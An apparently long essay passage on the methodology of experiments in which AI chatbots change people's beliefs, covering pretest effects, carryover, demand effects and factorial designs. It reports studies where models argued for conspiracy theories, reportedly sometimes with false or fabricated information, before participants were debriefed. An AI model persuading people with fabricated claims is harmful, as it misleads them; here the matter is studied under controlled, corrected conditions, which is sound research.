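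The Belief-First group had also done some explaining before their first rating, because the opening question asked everyone to name a theory and say why they found it compelling. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of a second, more detailed round of writing. If writing the first few sentences is enough to make people notice gaps in their theory, or become more convinced of it, both groups' first ratings would already include that change.

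A subtler difference comes from the rule that the analysis included only people who rated their belief at 50 or higher. In this experiment, the researchers assigned people to groups before asking them to describe their theories, so the rule applied to ratings given after the elaboration task in the Baseline group and before it in the Belief-First group. If writing out the evidence lowers some people from 55 to 45, the analysis drops them from the Baseline group but keeps similar people in the Belief-First group. This would make Baseline's average first rating too high and hide part of the drop the task caused.

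The bias is probably small, because only 96 of about 1,500 people (6%) failed the rule across the whole experiment. If the task had pushed the ratings of an extra 3% of the Baseline group down to about 45, removing those people would have raised the group's average by about 1 point, which is still half the observed gap in first ratings.

A technical fault also affected who entered the analysis. For about the first 20 hours of recruitment, the automatic check for whether people had described a conspiracy belief failed in the Belief-First and Abstracted Summary groups. Costello and colleagues later classified most of the affected answers and excluded the remaining 47 people. The fault affected only early participants, and there is no obvious reason why they would be easier or harder to persuade.

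### Whether elaborating makes people more receptive

Changing the order can't show whether elaborating makes the conversation more persuasive. Everyone completed the elaboration task before talking to the chatbot, so k cancels out in the derivation, and the comparison would look much the same whether k was zero or 5 points.

Comparisons with the other groups in the experiment can't show whether writing out evidence first makes the conversation more effective, because all eight did so. The treated and control participants in the second 2026 experiment did too. Rabb and colleagues' participants also described their evidence before the chat, so the effect on ratings of the researchers' sentence doesn't settle the question either. Even when the rated sentence leaves out a participant's own evidence, having just thought about that evidence could still make the conversation change her rating more.

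To estimate k, researchers would have to let some people talk to the chatbot without doing the elaboration task. The chatbot would then have less information about their reasons, so a weaker effect could be due to that or to the participants being less receptive.

Every group in these experiments gave a first rating of some kind, so any effect of giving one would be present in the Baseline, Belief-First and Abstracted Summary groups.

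## Does asking before the conversation change the answer given after it?

Costello and colleagues moved the first rating but never dropped it, so their experiments can't show how participants would have answered after the chat without it. A woman who has already rated her belief in a Kennedy assassination plot at 80 may give a different rating after the chat than someone with the same opinion who hasn't rated it before. When answering a question changes later answers to it, psychologists call the change a pretest effect.

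### How a first answer could affect a second

The wish to appear consistent should make the measured fall in belief too small. Someone who remembers answering 80 may feel foolish answering 50 eight minutes later, so she answers 65 instead. Control participants have little change to understate, so subtracting their fall doesn't remove the distortion.

If participants guess what the study is about, the measured fall in belief should be too large. Without a first rating, a participant would still know which view the AI was arguing for, but she would have less reason to expect anyone to compare two answers.

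Answering before the conversation can also help people report a real change. Suppose a participant's confidence falls from 80 to 70 during the chat. Both levels feel to her like "probably true", so if she hadn't given a number beforehand, she might click near that label, at 75, as she would have before the chat. If she remembers answering 80, she can report the drop by choosing a lower number.

Asking a participant about the plot before the conversation draws her attention to it, but it isn't obvious whether this makes her more or less likely to change her mind. She may read the AI's rebuttal more carefully, or she may start preparing her defence. In the conspiracy experiments, the slider probably draws little extra attention, since participants have already named a theory and explained why they find it convincing.

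### Solomon's four groups

In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed randomising who answers the first question as well as who gets the treatment. Half of the participants rate the statement before the conversation and half don't. Within each half, participants are randomly assigned to have the persuasive chat or not. Everyone rates the statement at the end.

| Invented average ratings at the end | After control chat | After persuasive chat | Treatment effect |
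|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the statement beforehand | 79 | 67 | 12 |
| No first rating | 80 | 65 | 15 |

Let C and T be the average final ratings after the control and persuasive chats, with a subscript 1 for people who gave a first rating and 0 for people who didn't. Then

pretest sensitisation = (C₁ − T₁) − (C₀ − T₀)

In the example, this is 12 − 15 = −3, so the first rating makes the conversation look 3 points, or a fifth, less effective. Most chatbot experiments fill in only the top row, while a post-only design, which measures belief only after the treatment, fills in only the bottom row. The bottom row is closer to ordinary life, since few people rate their beliefs before talking to a chatbot.

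Rearranging the formula gives (C₁ − C₀) − (T₁ − T₀), the pretest effect among controls minus the pretest effect among treated participants. Here, giving a first rating lowers the controls' final ratings by 1 point and raises the treated participants' by 2. The average pretest effect across everyone is only half a point, so a researcher who looked only at that average would miss the 3-point loss. Conversely, if a first rating raised every final rating by 5 points, the pretest effect would be large and sensitisation would be zero.

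As with the elaboration task, an ordinary control group removes an effect that is the same in both groups, but it does not remove sensitisation, in which asking beforehand changes the treatment effect. Estimating sensitisation takes many more participants than estimating a treatment effect, because it is the difference between two treatment effects, one measured with the earlier question and one without it.

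### What happens when researchers randomise the first question

Political scientists have mostly used post-only designs because they feared that asking the question beforehand would distort the result. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six studies. Asking the question both before and after the treatment tended to produce the same treatment effects as asking it only after, with much greater precision.

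Part of their explanation was that people can't stay consistent with an answer they have forgotten. In their experiment on genetically modified food, about 40% of respondents gave a different answer the second time, yet 59% said their attitude had stayed the same. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, counted 88 studies that cited the earlier paper solely to justify asking twice.

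Six earlier studies on students and volunteers from online panels could easily have missed a modest distortion, so Jordan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13,163 American adults. They drew participants from AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits its members by random sampling, and from two opt-in panels, Prolific and Lucid. Each person took part in six short experiments. The researchers asked the question only once in two of them, chosen at random for each person, and twice in the other four.

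Like a chatbot study, three of the experiments had a treated group and a control or comparison group. One told some respondents that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. Another told some respondents which party favours importing prescription drugs from Canada, and measured how far this pushed Democrats and Republicans apart. The third gave people either favourable or unfavourable information about genetically modified food.

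| Treatment effect in points out of 100, without → with a first question | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | 8.9 → 6.5 | 11.1 → 6.8 | 6.3 → 5.6 |
| Drug imports | 12.5 → 5.5 | 9.6 → 7.2 | 11.0 → 7.7 |
| Modified food | 16.2 → 12.9 | 18.0 → 16.2 | 14.4 → 12.4 |

The effect was smaller in all nine comparisons when people were also asked before the conversation, although only three of the differences were statistically significant individually. When the comparisons were pooled, the effect was 21% smaller.

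The remaining three experiments compared question wordings, such as support for spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", so asking twice meant giving the same person both wordings. The pooled loss was 15% and not statistically significant, largely because one result went strongly the other way. That result came from Prolific, where moving a proposed methadone clinic further from the respondent's home raised support by 7.1 points among people who saw one version and by 12.6 points among people who saw both.

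Across all 18 comparisons, the average loss was 20%, with an interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, a later version of the paper, also reports consistent losses. In the AmeriSpeak foreign aid experiment, the loss was about 2.4 points, or roughly 0.09 standard deviations. A loss of that size is easy to miss in an experiment with fewer than thousands of participants.

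Researchers often put the two questions as far apart as they can, hoping that people will forget their first answer. Jordan and colleagues randomly varied the distance from zero to about 20 survey items and found that greater distance didn't help. Each extra item was associated with a treatment effect about 1.4% smaller. They advise caution about this result because people with a long gap had also answered other repeated questions in between and may have learned to expect them. Most respondents also finished the whole survey in five to ten minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens when the first question comes days earlier.

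It's not clear that consistency causes the loss. Jordan and colleagues asked people whether their view had changed since the first question. Compared with the post-only design, the treatment effect was 54% smaller among those who answered correctly and only 2% smaller among those who answered incorrectly. One would expect this if people who remember their first answer stick to it. But more than four-fifths of those who answered correctly had given the same answer twice, and a group made up mostly of people whose answers didn't change is bound to show a small effect. Jordan and colleagues point out this kind of selection and call the result suggestive.

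Some evidence suggests that asking beforehand can instead make a treatment look more persuasive. In *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, McDonald and Hanmer (2025) tested two competing predictions. Asking the same people repeatedly should make arguments look less persuasive if people anchor on their first answer, but more persuasive if it gives them an opportunity to revise that answer. Their two survey experiments supported the second prediction. The experiments used arguments for and against policies, which have more in common with a persuasive chatbot than a change of wording does. Whether asking first increases or decreases the measured effect may well depend on whether the treatment gives people an explicit reason to change their minds.

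### Precision against bias

Jordan and colleagues still recommend a first question for most experiments. With equal sample sizes, asking one typically halved the standard error, the usual measure of how much an estimate varies by chance. Achieving the same reduction by recruiting more people would take about four times as many. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment needs around 1,000 people without a first question and between 200 and 600 with one, depending on how closely the two answers correlate.

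They also simulated a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, assuming that a first question shrinks the effect by 20% and halves the standard error. With about 400 people, the estimate was off by an average of 0.079 without a first question and 0.052 with one. With about 1,600 people, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.040 and 0.041. With a larger sample, the estimate without a first question would be closer to the true effect.

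This break-even sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, because the bias is a fixed share of the effect while the standard error doesn't depend on it. If a conversation shifts belief by half a standard deviation, two and a half times the simulated effect, the break-even sample is about 1,600/6.25, or roughly 250 people. The second 2026 conspiracy experiment had 903. If the 20% loss applies to chatbots, experiments of that size would have measured the conversation's effect more accurately without the first rating.

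The gain in precision is probably smaller for chatbots too. Adjusting for a first rating multiplies the standard error by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two ratings within a group, so halving the standard error requires a correlation of about 0.87. The correlation is probably lower in the conspiracy experiments, because the first ratings are bunched in the upper half of the scale and people respond very differently to similar conversations. Combining the regression slope from the second 2026 experiment (0.89) with the spreads from the first (15.6 points before the chat, 24.6 after) gives a correlation of only about 0.56 among treated participants, which would reduce the standard error by 17%. This estimate is rough because it mixes two experiments and assumes that the slope is the same in both groups.

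On the other hand, researchers in these experiments also use the first rating to identify believers, admitting only people at 50 or above. A researcher who drops the first rating has to select believers another way, such as with a question about conspiracy theories in general or a survey some weeks earlier. Otherwise the group without a first rating would include sceptics, and comparing the groups would mix the effect of the question with a difference in who took part.

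### From a survey question to a ten-minute conversation

The short surveys help show how large sensitisation might be, but they are a poor guide to its direction in a chatbot experiment. Their treatments were a sentence or two about policies that many respondents had probably thought little about. A person who has chosen her own conspiracy theory and rated it at 80 has more reason to keep her later answer consistent with her first. But she also receives far stronger reasons to change her answer, and can attribute the change to the evidence rather than to fickleness.

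About 70% of the answers in Jordan and colleagues' three treatment-and-comparison experiments were the same both times, but sticking to a previous answer may also be harder on a slider. Repeating "somewhat support" is easy, while few people could return a slider to exactly 83 after reading a thousand words. They would still remember roughly where it had been, so using a slider should reduce the first answer's influence without removing it.

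In the conspiracy experiments, participants also commit to their theory in writing before they first rate it on the slider. Removing that first rating leaves the written commitment in place, so it might change the second rating less than removing a lone survey question would. Measuring the effect of making any commitment at all would require removing the written answers too.

The model normally receives the first rating along with its instructions, and a chatbot told that a person's rating is 95 may argue differently from one given no rating. Skipping the first rating for half the participants would therefore change both what they were asked and what the model was told about them. To isolate the effect of asking, researchers would have to withhold the rating from the model in every group.

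The results still give a rough idea of how much a first rating could change the effect. The full conversation in the second 2026 experiment had a treatment effect of 13.2 points. Without a first rating, the effect would have been 16.5 points if the rating shrank it by a fifth, or 11 points if the rating enlarged it by a fifth. In the clinic experiment on Prolific, seeing both versions enlarged the effect by 76%, the most in any of Jordan and colleagues' 18 comparisons. Inflation that large would still leave an effect of about 7.5 points in the 2026 experiment.

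So the first rating probably didn't produce most of the reported change, and the best-measured survey results suggest asking for one first makes the change look smaller. Jakesch and colleagues also found that writing assistants shifted opinions without any first rating, though few people had firm views on the topic.

### When one person has several conversations

Some experiments, such as Teng and colleagues' study of moral judgements, give each participant several conversations. Comparing each participant with herself removes the large differences between people, so these experiments need fewer participants. But the first conversation may still affect the rating she gives after the second, an effect statisticians call carryover.

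Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out what it does to the result when each person receives two conditions in random order. Their examples are survey experiments, but the algebra applies equally to chats. Suppose each participant has one persuasive and one neutral chat and, after each, rates a different conspiracy theory that she believes. The persuasive chat lowers belief in the theory it covers by 12 points. It also leaves her more sceptical in general, so that if the neutral chat comes second, her rating after it is 6 points lower than it would have been. (The 6 points are invented, but Costello and colleagues found a fall of about that size for theories the AI had not discussed.)

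| Order of the chats | Fall at the first rating | Fall at the second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive, then neutral | 12 | 6 |
| Neutral, then persuasive | 0 | 12 |
| Persuasive minus neutral | 12 | 6 |

Pooling the two periods means averaging 12 and 6, which gives 9 points instead of the true 12. In general, if τ is the treatment effect and δ is the average carryover among people who had the neutral chat first minus the average carryover among people who had the persuasive chat first, then

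pooled estimate = (τ + τ + δ)/2 = τ + δ/2

Here δ is 0 − 6 = −6, and half of that accounts for the missing 3 points. Carryover doesn't bias the estimate if it is equal in both orders. For example, if the first chat tired people and lowered their next rating by 2 points in either order, the two drops would cancel.

Liu and Zhang advise against the usual rule, which is to test whether the carryover differs between the orders and pool the periods if the test finds no difference. They object that the test is weak. The welfare-wording experiment from Clifford and colleagues' paper, which used a three-point scale, had an 80% chance of detecting a treatment effect of 0.20 points, but a difference in carryover had to be 0.34 points to have the same chance of detection. When Liu and Zhang altered the data to create a carryover difference of 0.20 points, the test did not detect it. A researcher following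 the usual rule would therefore have pooled the periods and reported a biased estimate.

Choosing an estimate in this way also makes the published interval too narrow. In simulations based on the same experiment, intervals meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so 92% of the time when there was no gap, but only 43% of the time when the gap was 0.19 points. Recruiting more people doesn't correct the pooled estimate, which in the chatbot example would converge on 9.

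Liu and Zhang suggest calculating how large the gap would have to be to make the result statistically non-significant. As a multiple of the pooled estimate, that gap is 2(1 − 1.96/|t|), where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. With t = 6, it would be 1.35 times the estimate. Across the eight papers they examined, the observed gaps averaged about 0.35 times the estimate, while the gaps needed to make the results non-significant averaged 1.17 times. The direction of an effect is therefore usually reliable, but its size is less so, because a gap of 0.35 times the estimate puts the estimate off by about 18%.

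They worry less about experiments in which everyone answers the same first question before receiving different treatments, as in most chatbot studies. They argue that because everyone answers the question, its average effect may be the same in both groups and cancel out. But the foreign aid, drug import and modified food experiments had this structure, and Jordan and colleagues found a smaller treatment effect with a first question in all nine comparisons, so a shared first question can evidently affect treated and untreated people differently.

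If a study has several conversations per person, researchers can fall back on the ratings given after the first one. These ratings form an ordinary randomised experiment, and carryover between conversations can't affect them. In the example, they give the correct estimate of 12 points, though with a wider margin of error than the pooled figure.

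## Do the ratings report what people believe?

A participant can move the slider from 80 to 66 without becoming any less sure of her conspiracy theory. She may have realized that the researchers hoped the chatbot would persuade her, and given the answer she thinks they want. Psychologists call this a demand effect. People may do it to be helpful, or because they would rather not admit that they still believe the theory after reading a thousand words against it.

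An unrelated control conversation doesn't remove demand, because controls get no hint about which way to move. Let d_T be the part of the treated group's fall that comes from demand, and d_C the same quantity among controls. Then

estimated effect = real effect + d_T − d_C

Demand barely changes the control group's ratings (d_C is close to zero), so nearly all of its effect on the treated group's ratings (d_T) stays in the estimate. If demand lowered treated participants' ratings by 5 points, only 8.2 points of the 13.2-point effect in the second 2026 conspiracy experiment would be real change. To measure d_T, researchers need to vary the hint separately from the arguments.

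### Announcing the AI's aim

In the first 2026 experiment, Costello and colleagues told 132 participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. If people lower their ratings to please researchers, those told the AI's aim should lower them more. Ratings in this group fell by 9.1 points (interval 5.7 to 12.5), compared with 10.9 in the Baseline group. After adjustment, the fall was 1.8 points smaller than in the Baseline group (interval 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger).

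This is weaker evidence against demand effects than it may seem. Baseline participants also learned the AI's aim when its first message argued against them, so the announcement added little information. The announcement also described the AI's aim, which may differ from the researchers' aim. A participant could suppose that the researchers were studying how well people resist persuasion. Finally, the announcement might have had two effects that nearly cancelled. For example, if it added three points of compliance and reduced persuasion by five points, the result would be about the difference that Costello and colleagues found.

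The No Facts group sets a more useful limit on the effect of demand. The model openly disagreed with those participants too, but their ratings fell by only 3.8 points, and the upper end of the interval is 6.3. If demand is equally strong with and without evidence, it probably explains no more than about 6 of the 10.9 points in the Baseline group. But demand may be stronger with evidence, because a participant who would like to oblige may want a respectable reason for changing her answer, and a page of facts about the gunshots gives her a better one than a story about childhood treasure.

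### A message without an argument

Rabb and colleagues' experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories included a test for demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. One of the three groups chatted with the AI about working from home, then read a short message saying that an AI had concluded that their belief was a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous. The message made the researchers' view fairly obvious but offered no counterargument. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study, according to ADL's *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025).

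| Group | Average fall in belief | Extra fall after the persuasive conversation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | about 14.9 | |
| Unrelated chat, then the message | about 5.6 | 9.3 (6.4 to 12.1) |
| Unrelated chat only | about 1.8 | 13.1 (10.5 to 15.7) |

(The 14.9 comes from published averages of 82.3 before the conversation and 67.4 after it. The other two falls come from subtracting the differences in the last column, so they are approximate.)

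The message therefore lowered belief by about 3.8 points more than the unrelated chat alone. If answers vary about equally in the three groups, the margin of error is roughly 3 points either way. For the researchers' own sentences about the theories, the difference is 2.6 points.

Rabb and colleagues conclude that demand can't explain their result. Even if demand accounted for all 3.8 points and were just as strong in the persuasive conversation, 9.3 of the 13.1 points (about 71%) would remain.

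The 3.8 points may overstate demand. Learning that an AI has judged your belief to be a conspiracy theory is some reason to doubt it, at least if you trust AI, so part of that fall may be sincere. The figure may also understate demand, because a person reads the message in a few seconds, while the persuasive conversation argues the point for several minutes. Someone who learns that her belief is dangerous may also be annoyed enough to keep her rating where it was. Rand's slides for a talk, *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues*, describe this group differently, as one in which the AI tried to debunk the theory but could not use evidence. The report's methods section is more detailed and probably more reliable. If the slides are right, the group was closer to the No Facts group and received a stronger hint than a single message would give.

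The experiment contains another, less direct check. Participants rated how favourably they viewed Jews and ten other groups, before and after the session. Anyone who guessed that the study was about antisemitism could have tried to please the researchers by raising their rating of Jews. Across all participants, the persuasive conversation raised that rating by only about 1 point compared with the unrelated chat (interval −0.6 to 2.5). The rating rose clearly only among the 266 people who had started below the midpoint, by 7.3 points compared with the unrelated chat and 6.1 compared with the message. If participants had generally wanted to please the researchers, more of them should have raised their ratings, although those who already gave high ratings had less room to do so.

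### Why a warning can weaken persuasion itself

A larger study tested what happens in political conversations when people know an AI's intentions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which is not yet peer reviewed, reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In one, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, they discussed one of fifteen political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. Before the conversation, randomly chosen participants read a warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which answer the AI would argue for.

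| Warning | Reduction in movement toward the AI's side, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | 1.8 (0.7 to 2.9) |
| Fifteen questions, general warning | 3.2 (0.0 to 6.5) |
| Fifteen questions, warning that also gave the AI's direction | 3.5 (0.1 to 6.9) |

When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results as percentages, the warnings had reduced attitude change by 48.1%, with an interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. A participant who wants to give the expected answer needs to know which way the AI will argue. If demand were the main cause of attitude change, telling participants the direction should have increased it, but those who were told changed no more than those who had read only the general warning. As in the conspiracy experiment, though, everyone could tell the direction once the AI began to argue.

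A warned participant may change her mind less and report that honestly, so the 48% can't be read as the share of persuasion that is really demand. People who notice that someone is trying to persuade them tend to resist, an idea psychologists call persuasion knowledge. They look for counterarguments and wonder what the speaker has left out. This is often sensible. Five facts in favour of denser housing, for example, are weaker evidence if the speaker searched for favourable facts and ignored the rest.

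The warning may also make participants think the researchers want them to be sceptical, and helpful participants might then keep their ratings the same. Suppose that ratings move 8 points without a warning and 4 with one. The warning may have halved real persuasion, or all 4 missing points may have come from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which the warning discouraged. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the warning changes both how people judge the arguments and what they think the researchers want.

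The 48% also depends on whether regression to the mean is counted as part of the movement. The AI always argued against a person's first answer unless it lay between 40 and 60, so some of the movement without a warning was regression to the mean, which a warning can't reduce. If regression accounted for 2 of the 8 points in the example, the warning would have cut the remaining movement from 6 points to 2, or by two-thirds.

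These results don't clearly conflict with the much smaller effect of telling conspiracy believers the AI's aim. A 48% cut in the Baseline fall would be 5.2 points, which is inside the interval for that group. Orchinik and Rand also suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes. People warned about selective evidence can still check a factual claim themselves.

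### Stating the hoped-for answer

Researchers who dismiss demand effects in these experiments also rely on evidence from survey experiments in general. Rabb and colleagues cite Mummolo and Peterson's *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), among other work, as finding very little evidence of demand effects online. This makes a large demand effect less likely, but a persuasive chat may be more prone to one than a short survey text. The chat makes it unusually plain which way the researchers want beliefs to change. It also resembles a social exchange, so participants may feel that it would be rude or stubborn not to change their rating at all.

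De Quidt and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to bound demand effects (changes people make to their answers to suit what they think researchers want) without assuming they are small. Researchers tell one randomly chosen group that they hope for a high answer and another that they hope for a low one. If these requests are at least as strong as any hint in the ordinary procedure, and people don't respond by doing the opposite, the average answer without any hint should lie between the two groups' averages.

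For a chatbot experiment, the researchers would make both requests in the treated group and in the control group.

| Invented average falls in belief | Researchers say they hope for a low rating | Researchers say they hope for a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat | 15 | 10 |
| Control chat | 3 | −1 |

Without demand, the treated group's ratings would fall by 10 to 15 points, and the control group's would change by anything from a 1-point rise to a 3-point fall. The treatment effect would therefore be between 10 − 3 = 7 points and 15 + 1 = 16 points. This range is wide because it allows for demand that pushes the two groups in opposite directions. If the requests barely changed anyone's answer, the range would shrink to a point or two, and demand would no longer be a serious worry. None of the conspiracy experiments described here told participants which rating the researchers hoped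 for, so nobody can yet calculate such a range for them.

### Ratings after the debriefing

Costello and colleagues ran experiments in which models argued both for and against conspiracy theories. Participants who had heard the case for a theory received a correction and then rated the theory a third time. For the correction, they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, confirmed that they understood this, and then talked to a new copy of the model, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim.

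The correction more than reversed the increase. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points during the persuasive conversation, then fell by 19.2 after the correction, ending 5.8 points below where it started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points after the correction and ended 3.2 below the start. One participant in the second experiment, who was unsure whether the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour, gave ratings of 49, 99 and 10 in a single session.

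This reversal could be a sincere response to evidence. Someone who learns that the best arguments for chemtrails relied on invented facts has good reason to doubt the theory more than she did at first. But the third rating is also unusually exposed to demand effects, because the researchers had just told participants in writing that they had probably read false claims. Few participants could have doubted which answer the researchers considered correct. The reversal shows that ratings can go down as easily as up, which is reassuring for the ethics of such experiments, but it can't show whether either change was sincere.

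The first change in ratings is harder to explain by demand effects. Belief ratings rose about as much when the AI argued for a conspiracy theory as they fell when it argued against one. If a wish to look sensible were important, the falls should have been larger than the rises, because a participant with that wish would be unlikely to report more belief in a theory like chemtrails. However, a participant who simply follows the AI's lead would move in both directions, so this result doesn't rule out that kind of compliance.

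### What people would post

People can easily change their ratings because doing so has no consequences for them. One test is whether they also act differently. The first version of the conspiracy-promotion paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), had three experiments. The later version adds a fourth, in which 1,272 people wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Language models scored how strongly each post supported the theory, without information about which conversation its writer had had.

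After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Arguments for a theory had much less effect on posting. The share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, 8.5 with Grok 4 and 4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Yet the same three models had raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. (A fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when the researchers told it to promote them.)

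Costello and colleagues use this contrast as an argument against demand effects. They reason that participants could guess what the researchers wanted equally well for both questions, so demand should have changed their stated willingness to post along with their belief. This assumes that complying was equally easy on both questions, which it probably wasn't. Moving a slider toward "probably true" commits a person to very little, but saying she would spread a conspiracy theory under her own name could embarrass her even in a survey, so she might comply only on the first question.

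Another of their results makes it harder to use posting as a check on belief. The gap in posting between the two kinds of conversation was just as large among people whose belief had not moved toward the AI's position. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about sharing something that may be false. This seems reasonable, since someone can believe in a plot but think the evidence is too weak to post. But someone who wanted to appear responsible would give the same answers. Changes in belief and in posting were only moderately correlated, at 0.41 when the AI argued for the theory and 0.34 when it argued against it, so the change in one accounts for about 17% and 12% of the variation in the other. The researchers also recorded only what people said they would post, because they thought it unethical to have anyone publish the posts.

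### Real money

In the last experiment of their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action that cost participants money. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, each person had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional canvassers, or an AI that kept to a neutral topic.

| Conversation | Extra donation compared with the neutral chat (95% interval) |
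|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3p (16.6p to 26.0p) |
| Professional canvasser | 6.6p (1.5p to 11.6p) |

A donation is better evidence than a rating because the participant gives up money, but 21p is a small amount to give up to please someone who has just spent ten minutes asking for it. The comparison between the AI and the canvassers is more informative. Both asked for the same donation to the same charity, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person, so the two groups could tell equally well what their partner wanted. But those who had talked with the AI gave 14.7p more (interval 11.3p to 18.1p). Simply wanting to do what was expected doesn't explain that gap, although the AI may have been better at making people feel that they ought to give.

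The same reasoning applies to attitudes. In one of their policy experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made some AI persuaders write messages about as short and slow as a human debater's. These persuaders argued for the same positions as the unrestricted AI, so the hint was the same, but their effect was 4.2 points smaller (interval 2.8 to 5.5). Ratings evidently depend on more than which side the persuader argues for.

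When the researchers offered the same choice again about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect the effects on giving, and the AI's advantage over the canvassers was 1.4p (interval −2.2p to 5.0p). A real donation on the day of the conversation therefore doesn't guarantee a lasting change. The first donations may still have been sincere, since people who give because a conversation moved them may need to be moved again before they give again.

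Behaviour is also an imperfect test of a rating because different things can influence the two. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. They add that conversations dense with information, the kind that changed attitudes most, were less effective at producing political action. If so, researchers can't assume that the methods that change attitude ratings most will also produce the most petition signatures or donations. But a person may sincerely come to support a policy and still not sign a petition for it, so a weak link with behaviour doesn't by itself show that participants gave the ratings they thought the researchers wanted.

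### Whether lasting effects rule out demand

Hackenburg and colleagues write that effects that last for months are hard to reconcile with people "saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear". Costello and colleagues make the same point about the two-month follow-up of their first 2024 study. A participant who lowered her rating to be agreeable has little reason to do so again months later, when a chatbot hasn't just argued with her.

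The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it protects only the part of the effect that lasted. Suppose that d points of the immediate effect E(0) are demand and disappear completely before the follow-up, and that R is the share of the real change that remains. Then the effect at follow-up is

E(t) = R × (E(0) − d)

In the policy experiments, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 at the follow-up. If there was no demand, real change faded to about 15% of its original size. If real change faded only to 39%, as in the earlier one-month follow-up, the immediate effect contained 4.9 points of real change and 8 points of demand. The follow-up result fits both accounts. Demand could explain at most the 11 points that had disappeared by the follow-up, and only if real change didn't fade at all.

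| Experiment | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | Most that vanishing demand could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2024 conspiracy study, two months | 16.8 | at least about 14.5 | about 2.3 |
| Rabb and colleagues, five weeks | 13.1 | about 6.4 | about 6.7 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy attitudes, about ten months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 11.0 |

(The figures for follow-ups are central estimates, except in the first row, which uses the less favourable end of the interval and assumes that controls' ratings stayed the same. The 6.4 is 49% of 13.1.)

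The argument is therefore strong for the 2024 conspiracy study but weak for policy attitudes. The antisemitism experiment also shows that the treated group's ratings alone can understate how much of the effect was lost. Five weeks after the conversation, their average had risen only from 67.4 to 70.3, so most of the initial fall seemed to have lasted. But Rabb and colleagues attribute most of the lost effect to falling ratings among controls. If the treated participants' ratings would have fallen in the same way without the conversation, that decline could have hidden a larger rebound.

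Demand might also persist at the follow-up. The same researchers send it, and Rabb and colleagues showed participants the AI's summary of their belief again before asking them to rate it. Someone who remembers that a chatbot spent several minutes arguing against that belief can still guess which answer would please the researchers. Demand seems unlikely to sustain a 14-point fall for two months, since people would have to remember the study and still care about its success. It could more easily account for an effect as small as the 1.9 points left in the policy experiments.

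## Designs that separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of measuring it

Each experiment so far varies one or two steps of the procedure and holds the rest constant. Costello and colleagues, for example, moved the first rating but had all participants write out their evidence. To separate the effects of several steps, researchers can run a factorial experiment, which randomises each step independently so that every combination occurs.

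| Step | Versions | Rival explanation it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Persuasive or unrelated | Regression to the mean, and anything else that would have lowered ratings without the arguments |
| First rating | Given or skipped | Pretest sensitisation, in which giving a number makes the conversation more or less effective |
| Elaboration task | Done or skipped | A task confound, in which writing out the evidence lowers belief or makes the conversation more effective |
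| Second rating | Straight after the chat or a month later | A temporary change, either in belief or only in what people report |

Varying four steps, with two versions of each, makes 16 groups. Varying only whether participants have the conversation and whether they give a first rating would make Solomon's four groups. Researchers could also bound demand effects in the same experiment by randomising which answer they tell participants they hope for.

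*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used the usual kind of follow-up. People talked about politics with a chatbot, answered the main questions straight afterwards, and answered them again at least a month later. The factorial experiment instead randomises the time of the second rating, so people in the one-month groups give no rating straight after the chat that they could later remember and repeat.

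### Reading the effects off the group averages

Suppose researchers run this experiment and average over the first-rating and delay groups.

| Invented average final ratings | After control chat | After persuasive chat | Conversation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without elaboration | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| With elaboration | 79 | 66 | 13 |
| Elaboration effect | 1 | 4 | |

The average conversation effect is (10 + 13)/2 = 11.5 points, and the average elaboration effect is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 points. The interaction, which is how much elaborating changes the conversation effect, is 13 − 10 = 3 points. The difference between the two elaboration effects is the same, 4 − 1 = 3 points.

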